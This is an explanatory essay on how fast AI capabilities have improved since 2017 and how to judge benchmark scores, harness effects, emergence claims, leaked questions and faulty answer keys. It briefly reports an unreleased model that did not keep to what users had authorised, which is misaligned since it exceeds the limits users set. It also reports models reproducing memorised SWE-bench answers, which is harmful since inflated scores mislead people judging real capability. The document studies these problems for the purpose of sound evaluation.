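# How fast AI capabilities have improved since 2017, and how to judge the pace

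## AI systems since 2017 and the terms used to measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that develops machines to do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a program. Since 2017 most of its best-known advances have come from deep learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from examples, and above all from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Almost everyone who follows the field agrees that these systems have become far more capable. It is harder to say how much they have improved, how quickly, and whether the pace is rising. People who argue about these questions often use the same term for different measures.

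### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units, and outputs other numbers, which might stand for "cat" or "dog". Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

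A training program sets a network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights, feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more examples until the developer's budget runs out. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, counts the Perceptron Mark I of 1957 as the first artificial neural network. It had 1,000 artificial neurons, learned from six examples, and could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right.

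A language model is a neural network trained mostly to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Henshall gives the example that a model trained on more text has more examples of "run" following "home" to learn from. To predict the next line of a computer program, a network must have learned something about how programs work. A model writes answers, translations, summaries and code by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

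### From the transformer to the models of late 2026

The usual starting date is 2017 because in June of that year a group of researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all the language models that followed. They tested it mainly on translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer takes in the whole passage at once and uses a step called attention to compute how much each token matters to every other token. Some earlier translation networks also used attention, but only as an addition to word-by-word reading. Because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at the same time, it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and developers could train much larger networks than before.

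Systematic measurement of AI also dates from 2017. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first of a series, separated "how much" AI there is (conference attendance, venture capital) from "how good" it is (how well computers understand images or prove theorems). It also discussed how difficult it is to compare machines with people. 2017 is a convenient starting point, but starting there leaves out some of deep learning's most famous gains. As Henshall recalls, a computer had already beaten a legendary player of the board game Go in 2016.

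The American company OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review based mostly on OpenAI's own documents, describes GPT-3 as more of a text engine than a finished assistant. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, which are mostly weights, and a user got it to do a task by typing a few worked examples and letting it continue the pattern. Chat models made this unnecessary. OpenAI trained GPT-3's successors further on human judgments of which answers were better, and with its ChatGPT, at the end of 2022, the user's part changed, in the review's words, from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text and did markedly better than GPT-3.5 on many professional and academic exams.

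In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts that reach a good result, and the models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's December 2026 study of business customers, describes reasoning models as central to the capability gains of the previous two years.

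Agents developed alongside them. An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) demonstrates a simple way to make one. AI Digest instructed GPT-4 to write a set phrase whenever it needed to run a command on a computer. A small program detected the phrase, ran the command and pasted the result back into the conversation. In the demonstration, the agent downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game, found a flaw in it and won every round. AI Digest noted that it had chosen a successful example and that agents in 2023 were unreliable.

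The newest models of autumn 2026 come from three American companies, which sell them more for long pieces of work than for conversation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for a customer's hardest projects. OpenAI had held back the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not keep well enough to what users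 had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### The vocabulary of testing

Capability means what a system can do under stated conditions. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems scored by the share of final answers that are correct. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If five models all score between 97% and 99%, the differences may reflect luck or mistakes in the answer key.

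A *human baseline* is the score of a specified group of people on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the foundation reports that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for move efficiency on 96% of the levels. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know who the people were, how long they had and what incentive they had to try hard.

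The *frontier* is the best system available at a given date. The public frontier excludes models that companies have not released, so it never included GPT-6.1 Astra. Which model is best can depend on the user. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but complained that it had gone backwards in many kinds of usefulness, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

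The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which determines its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. AI Digest reports that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, built four different agents on top of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude because the same model can be a much better or worse agent depending on its harness. Scores for commercial products can also reflect more than a single model. Afridi and colleagues explain that GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each question to one of them, so a score for "GPT-5" measures the whole system.

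*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It was about 700,000 for the Perceptron, by Henshall's account, and an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros) for GPT-4. *Inference compute* is the computing power a trained model uses to produce an answer. Turning up GPT-5.4's "reasoning effort" setting makes it use more inference compute on the same question. Training and inference differ enough that Google introduced separate chips for them in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Shivam 2026, *AI in 2026*).

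### Level, rate and acceleration

Someone who says that AI is "moving fast" may mean that systems are very capable now (the level), that they gain a lot each year (the rate), or that the yearly gain is itself growing (acceleration). If *C(t)* measures capability at time *t*, these are *C(t)*, its first derivative and its second derivative. None of the three determines the others. A pocket calculator, for example, outdoes any person at arithmetic but has not improved at it in decades.

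Suppose the best system scores 20, 30 and 40 on a test in three successive years. The level in the last year is 40, the rate is 10 points a year, and there is no acceleration. If the scores are instead 20, 30 and 50, the rate rises from 10 to 20 points a year, so progress has accelerated. Detecting acceleration takes at least three scores, and many more if the scores are noisy.

The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so yearly gains must shrink near the top of a test even if the systems keep improving as before. Other measures have no ceiling and grow by doubling. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years rises more and more steeply on an ordinary graph, but its doubling time stays at one year. For such a quantity, it makes sense to speak of acceleration only when the doubling time gets shorter,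 which is equivalent to the logarithm of the quantity curving upwards.

Public statements about AI mix claims about its level of ability with claims about its rate of improvement. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term usually taken to mean a system about as able as people across most intellectual work. His claim was about level, and it was loose because he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was talking about rate at a July 2023 United States Senate hearing, covered by Henshall, when he said the most important thing to understand about AI was "how fast it is moving".

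According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the speed of the company's own AI progress. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models, and its estimate has many uncertainties. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one company and doesn't show how capable the models are or whether the frontier as a whole has sped up.

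### Fast compared with what?

Amodei's remark also lacks a standard of comparison, and the choice of standard can change the conclusion. The most obvious one is earlier AI. Three years after AI Digest's rock-paper-scissors agent, Anthropic presented a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The difference is plainly large, but it is hard to quantify because the presenters selected both demonstrations and gave no count of failed attempts.

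Comparing results with forecasts gives a clearer measure of the pace. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a tournament, with thousands of dollars in prizes, in which contestants predicted how language models would do on several benchmarks. AI Digest reports that they expected scores on the MATH benchmark of 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The actual scores were about 50% and 70%. By this standard progress was very fast, though the gap partly reflects the forecasters' skill, and they did better in the next round.

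Human learning is an unreliable yardstick for AI progress. GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam three years after GPT-3, about as long as an American law student spends in law school. But the student is one person who was already an educated adult at the start, while GPT-4 was a new system trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The student also keeps learning at work, whereas GPT-4 could not learn from experience after its release. OpenAI stated this limit at the time, as Afridi and colleagues note.

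People outside the field care most about AI's effect on the world, which is less closely linked to test scores. OpenAI's study of its business customers used GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, to see which kinds of office work gained most when GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5. Departments with larger gains tended to shift more of their requests to the most capable models, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34. That accounts for about an eighth of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily arise by chance. Requests also don't measure results directly, since a firm can send many of them and get little done.

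### Turning a loose claim into one that can fail

Take the sentence "AI has improved enormously since 2017". Most people would nod at it, and nobody could ever show it to be wrong.

The systems need names first. A translation model from 2017 could not even attempt to write a program, so a comparison with it sets zero against something, which is true and not very informative. GPT-3, from 2020, is a better place to start, because a user could put almost any written task to it. Next comes the task. It would be easy to pick something with tidy numbers, such as the amount of text a model can handle at once: 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and 1 million for Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure in International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. Anyone can check that nearly 500-fold increase, but it concerns the size of the input, and capability is a matter of what the model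 does with it. Programming tasks that skilled people have done against the clock serve better, since human working time gives old and new models a common scale. The conditions have to be the same for both models, and "enormously" has to give way to a stated difference. The result might read:

On a fixed set of programming tasks, GPT-3 (2020) completes fewer than half of those that take skilled programmers five minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) completes at least half of those that take them a full working day. Both models have the same tools, one attempt at each task and no human help.

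The thresholds here are a hypothesis, and a test could disprove either half of it. If both halves hold, they show a difference in AI programming ability between the two dates, from which one can infer a high average rate of improvement over those six years. Showing that improvement accelerated would also require data on models from the years between, and a claim about AI in general would require data on other kinds of work.

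## Scores on individual tests, 2017 to 2026

Most claims about AI progress are based on a small number of public benchmarks. Eleven of them together cover 2018 to the end of 2026, and the later ones are much harder.

GLUE (2018) and its successor SuperGLUE (2019) are collections of short English reading exercises, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU (2020) has about 14,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, each with four answer options. MATH (2021) is the set of competition problems mentioned earlier. GPQA (2023) contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had a doctorate or were working towards one. In SWE-bench (2023), a model gets a real bug report from an open-source software project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) has 2,500 questions from specialists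 in many fields, and FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) has a few dozen research-level mathematics problems. The three ARC-AGI tests, a series that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. The first two use coloured grids, and the third uses small computer games whose rules and aims the player has to discover.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Human baseline | Recent high | Time to 90% |
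|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70% | 87% | 91% (2022) | 1.7 years |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5% | 90% | 91% (2022) | 1.7 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 90% (estimate for experts) | 92% (2024) | 3–4 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 40% (a doctoral student); 90% (an olympiad gold medallist) | 99% (500-problem subset, 2025) | 3–4 years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 65% (experts) | 95% (Diamond subset, April 2026) | 2 years |
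| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% | None | 94% (Verified subset, April 2026) | 2.5 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9% | None | 57% without tools (April 2026) | Not reached by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | None | 97.6% (corrected set, September 2026) | 1.2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (first contest, 2020) | 64% (average person) | 98.5% (September 2026) | 6 years |
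| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 62% of attempts | 91.25% (December 2026) | 1.7 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | People can solve every game | 81.2% (Standard harness, December 2026) | Not reached on the Standard harness |

The last column gives the time from a test's launch to the first published score of 90%, which is one measure of time to saturation. Several of the highest scores are companies' own figures. Anthropic reported those for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, all for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. OpenAI rounds GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath result up to 98% and calls the test saturated.

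### What the table leaves out

The launch scores and the highs were measured under different conditions. The systems that first did well on GLUE had trained on thousands of examples of its exercises. After GPT-3, researchers mostly gave a model a handful of examples or none. In its blog post *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Contextual AI attributes the slightly less steep progress curves of later tests to this stricter condition. Some of the question sets differ too. GPQA's launch score comes from a larger set than its Diamond subset of 198 better-checked questions, and SWE-bench's comes from 2,294 tasks, compared with 500 in its Verified subset.

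The scores in the ARC-AGI-2 row even come from different kinds of system. The launch figure is for commercial models. The highest score is from Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC Prize 2026 contest with a system built for these puzzles from open-source AI and run without internet access. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results, gives the previous year's winning score as 24.03%. It also mentions a network of 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, that was trained from scratch and reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is far above the big commercial models' scores at the test's launch, though nobody would call the small network more capable in general.

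"Time to saturation" also depends on the threshold, which is often the human baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models passed the experts' range on GPQA within about a year. Reaching 90% took two years. The experts' score was 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The human baselines for MATH are less reliable, since each of the two comes from one person. A model passed the doctoral student's 40% in 2022 and the gold medallist's 90% in 2024, so the year in which AI reached "human level" depends on which person is used for comparison.

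Models took longer to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. Google's T5 came within a point of SuperGLUE's baseline five months after the test's release, but no model passed it until early 2021. Contextual AI says that GLUE was saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster, which fits these dates if coming within a point of the baseline counts as saturation.

The last column shows no steady decline in how long tests last. MMLU lasted longer than GLUE, and ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest of all. How long a test lasts depends on how hard it was to begin with and how much effort people put into beating it, as well as on how fast AI is improving. The ARC-AGI series gives a somewhat better comparison, because all three tests follow the same basic idea. AI systems took six years to reach 90% on the first test and under two years on the second.

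Scores on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, have risen faster still. ARC Prize announced the test on 25 March 2026. That spring the foundation studied 160 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and both models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026). In the summer GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) calls "scandalous" for a model so good at programming. About two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score was on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%. Models score much higher with harnesses that let them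 carry more of their reasoning from move to move, so the harness matters when interpreting any of these scores.

### Landmarks outside language

Some of deep learning's best-documented gains came from systems that did one kind of task, not from chatbots. In the ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs and could offer five guesses for each. The winning error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to 15% in 2012, when a deep network won for the first time, and to under 4% in 2015. A trained person who tried the same task made about 5% errors, so Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 2015 as the year AI passed the human baseline in image classification. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat that version 100–0 the following year. Protein structure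 may be the clearest case, because nobody can look up the answers. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask entrants to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with laboratory methods. These three results are little evidence of how general AI had become, since the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, for example, could not label a photograph.

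### Floors, ceilings and odds

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score of 44% is therefore only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

A common remedy is to remove the guessing and then convert the score to odds. Let *s* be the score and *g* the score from guessing, both as fractions of 1. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, the share of answers it knows is

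*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

and the odds that it knows an answer are

*k* / (1 − *k*) = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *s*).

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when the test came out in 2020. Corrected for guessing with *g* = 0.25, its score was (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 25%. Its odds were 0.189 / 0.561, or 0.34, which is roughly one question answered without guessing for every three guessed. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. Its corrected score was about 82%, and its odds were 0.614 / 0.136, or 4.5, which is about nine questions answered without guessing for every two guessed. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the uncorrected score nearly doubled and the odds rose about thirteenfold.

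The conversion shows that small gains near the top of the scale can represent large improvements. On a four-option test, going from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 0.5 to 0.67, a factor of 1.33. Going from 90% to 95% eliminates half of the model's remaining errors and raises the odds from 6.5 to 14, a factor of more than two. An ordinary graph of scores would show both as the same five-point rise.

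Odds have weaknesses too. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but a model may have partial knowledge. If it can rule out two of four options and picks at random between the others, it scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers, though it may know none for certain. Near the ceiling, odds are also very sensitive to single questions. On a set of 43 problems, such as the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, a second answer marked wrong, whether through the model's mistake or an error in the answer key, cuts the odds from 42 to 20.5. The rise from about 5% to 97.6% is a more than 700-fold increase in the odds, but that figure rests on two or three problems solved at one end and about one missed at the other, and the problem set changed in between. It adds very little to the statement that models went from solving almost none of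 these problems to solving almost all of them.

Another common scale measures scores relative to human performance. In Contextual AI's graphs, −1 is the best score in the paper that introduced the test, and 0 is human performance. A result *X* becomes (*X* − human) / |start − human|. With experts at 89.8%, GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU becomes (86.4 − 89.8) / 45.9, or −0.07, so the model had covered 93% of the distance from GPT-3 to the experts. The scale puts very different tests on one graph, but it also makes the slope of a test's line depend on how badly the first models did, which the test's designers can influence.

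### How the choice of tests distorts the picture

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 and 39% on GPQA, a new test, that November. The model had not changed, but someone who followed only the best score on "the leading test of expert knowledge" would have seen it fall by more than half when GPQA replaced MMLU, and not return to its earlier level until late 2024.

The ARC-AGI tests show the same pattern. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first test in December 2024. In March 2025 the best systems scored under 5% on the second, and in March 2026 the best score on the newly released third test was below 1%. Because these scores come from different tests, plotting them as one line would wrongly suggest that AI got much worse over those fifteen months.

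Old tests can give the same impression, because their scores stop rising. The Stanford AI Index lists fifteen benchmarks that it dropped in 2024, twelve of which had shown no improvement over the previous year. It says this stagnation could mean that AI capabilities had plateaued or that researchers had moved to harder problems. The score at which progress stops helps to show which explanation is right. If scores stay at 40% for three years while people are trying to raise them, the models are stuck, but if they stay at 95%, the test probably has too little room left to show improvement. The safest check is to run the same models on both the old test and the new one, so that the two series overlap. GPT-4's scores on MMLU and GPQA provide such an overlap.

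Developers and testing firms often drop older tests too soon. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GPQA Diamond, the 500-problem version of MATH and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. It had replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a selection called HLE-Diamond. OpenAI's November launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), cover nine benchmarks and indices, none of which matches by name any of the eleven tests in the table. Retiring a saturated test makes sense, but it means that the newest models often have no published score on the tests with the longest records.

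Choosing questions because current models fail them produces the opposite distortion. Humanity's Last Exam excluded proposed questions that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly, which partly explains the low scores at launch.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose question writers draft 1,000 questions. The best current model always answers 500 of them correctly, gets another 200 right half the time, and never solves the remaining 300, so it would score about 60% on the full set. The writers run it once and keep only the questions it missed, which are the 300 it never solves and about 100 of the 200 it sometimes solves. Its recorded score on these 400 is zero. If the same model takes the test again, it gets about 50 questions right and scores 12.5%, although it hasn't improved. Next year's model solves all the questions the first model sometimes solved and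 half of those it never solved. On the 1,000 drafts, the best score would have risen from 60% to 85%, a gain of 25 points. On the published test, it rises from zero to 62.5%. Converting the scores to odds doesn't help, because the filter has removed the questions that would have shown how good the first model already was.

The later gains are still real, since next year's model does solve 150 problems that its predecessor could not. But scores on a filtered test that start near zero at launch should be expected to rise steeply even when underlying progress is moderate, so it is fairly safe to predict that models will soon do much better on such a test.

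Test makers still choose questions because current models get them wrong. In November 2026 researchers at Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose questions partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. To keep the test up to date, Google invites the public to send in everyday questions that today's models still get wrong (*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, 2026). Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but scores on them will climb quickly almost regardless of how fast AI improves overall.

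### The dispute over emergent abilities

On some tests, successively larger models score close to nothing until a slightly larger one does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They plotted scores against training compute and collected dozens of cases. GPT-3 models, for example, could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their accuracy rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with thirty to fifty times as much compute did far better.

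The finding worried people who study AI risk. If useful abilities appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in scores come mostly from how the tests are graded. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. As the model's accuracy per token improves steadily, its score stays near zero and then rises quickly.

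"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring makes abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models. It rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, based on how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and found that larger models improved gradually. Many of the original examples of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. Similarly strict rules also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

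This is a strong argument about why the graph has a sharp bend, but a weaker reason to ignore the bend. For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because one wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong, and a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. In those cases, a user would see the ability appear suddenly.

Humanity's First Exam shows how much the scoring rule can matter even for current models. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related prompts, their average score fell to 85.8%. Most of a drop that size is expected, since four independent successes at 97% each have a joint probability of 88.5%. A dozen models from three companies each succeeded at least once on 98.5% to 100% of question families,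 which would normally count as saturation. Under the consistency rule, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Later research partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On several tests, including MMLU, scores stayed at the guessing level until prediction error fell below a certain threshold, and then they rose. The threshold remained when the researchers used smoother scoring, which is unexpected under the 2023 argument. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and a larger group of colleagues found that multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one, and that this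 is hard to forecast from smaller models. So harsh scoring explains many of the jumps, perhaps most, but changing the scoring rule doesn't make every ability predictable.

The horizontal axis in all these studies is training compute or prediction error, not time. A company may train a small model and a large one in the same month, so a sudden jump between them does not show whether the frontier is advancing faster from year to year.

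Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made some progress on the forecasting problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on the task and found that the jump then appeared at a smaller size. By measuring how far the jump moved, they could in some cases predict where ordinary models would begin to succeed, using only models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute.

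## Checking whether a higher score means a better system

A model can outscore its predecessor because it is better at the work, but also because it has seen the answers, because someone corrected the test, or because the tester gave it a better harness. Five checks help to tell these cases apart. For claims about pace, a fault matters most if it grows over time. A fault that adds five points to every model's score makes them all look better than they are but doesn't change the yearly gain. One that adds nothing to the scores of 2023 models and ten points to those of 2026 models adds ten points to the apparent gain between those years.

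### Check 1: leaked questions

Some of the public text in a model's training data contains benchmark questions, often with the answers, a problem called contamination. A model can benefit from this without reciting an answer, just as a student can benefit from seeing an exam paper in advance.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions like those in the original test and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they had people write GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to have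 larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

SWE-bench is harder to rewrite because its tasks come from the histories of 12 open-source projects. OpenAI looked for memorised answers instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the first sign of memorisation was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

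OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the set, over 15 turns each. Another model graded how much they revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the task description and the fix word for word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models shown only a bug report can name the faulty file far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for other projects.

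This evidence doesn't show how many points the leaks added. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a gain of 30 tasks out of 500. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it probably shouldn't have been able to solve. Leaks could therefore explain that gain, though nobody has shown that they do. Leaks always raise scores, and they exaggerate the pace of improvement if newer models were trained on more of the test than older ones were.

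### Check 2: wrong questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench's hidden tests were written alongside the original repair, so passing them can require details that only the original programmer knew. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the Verified set that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

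In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were unsolvable, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a table of company figures in R&D World (2026), so it must have passed at least about 60 of them. Its training data may have included the fixes, it may have guessed the required names from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may be very hard rather than unsolvable.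 The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so the last ten points on this test are weak evidence of better programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

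Some tests in SWE-bench Pro lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while others raise them by checking too little to catch an incomplete fix. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken. But broken tasks can't account for the whole rise of about 417 passes. Even if all 249 had switched from fail to pass, about 168 additional passes would remain, a gain of 23 points.

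Errors in FrontierMath mostly hid progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review by Epoch, the research group that runs the test, found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were then higher across the board and the ranking of models was similar. A wrong answer key lowers strong models' scores the most, since weak models would have missed the problem anyway. In an earlier correction, in January 2026, Epoch fixed two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro turned out to have both right, which raised its score by four points, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

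Wrong answer keys make progress look slower until someone corrects them, and then the hidden gains appear all at once. They also make scores level off below 100%, even if systems keep improving. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in their answer key, so a model that knew everything might score about 93.5%. The best scores levelled off at 92%.

### Check 3: changed conditions

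On the day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two very different scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the set of games were the same. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue from it. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

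| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

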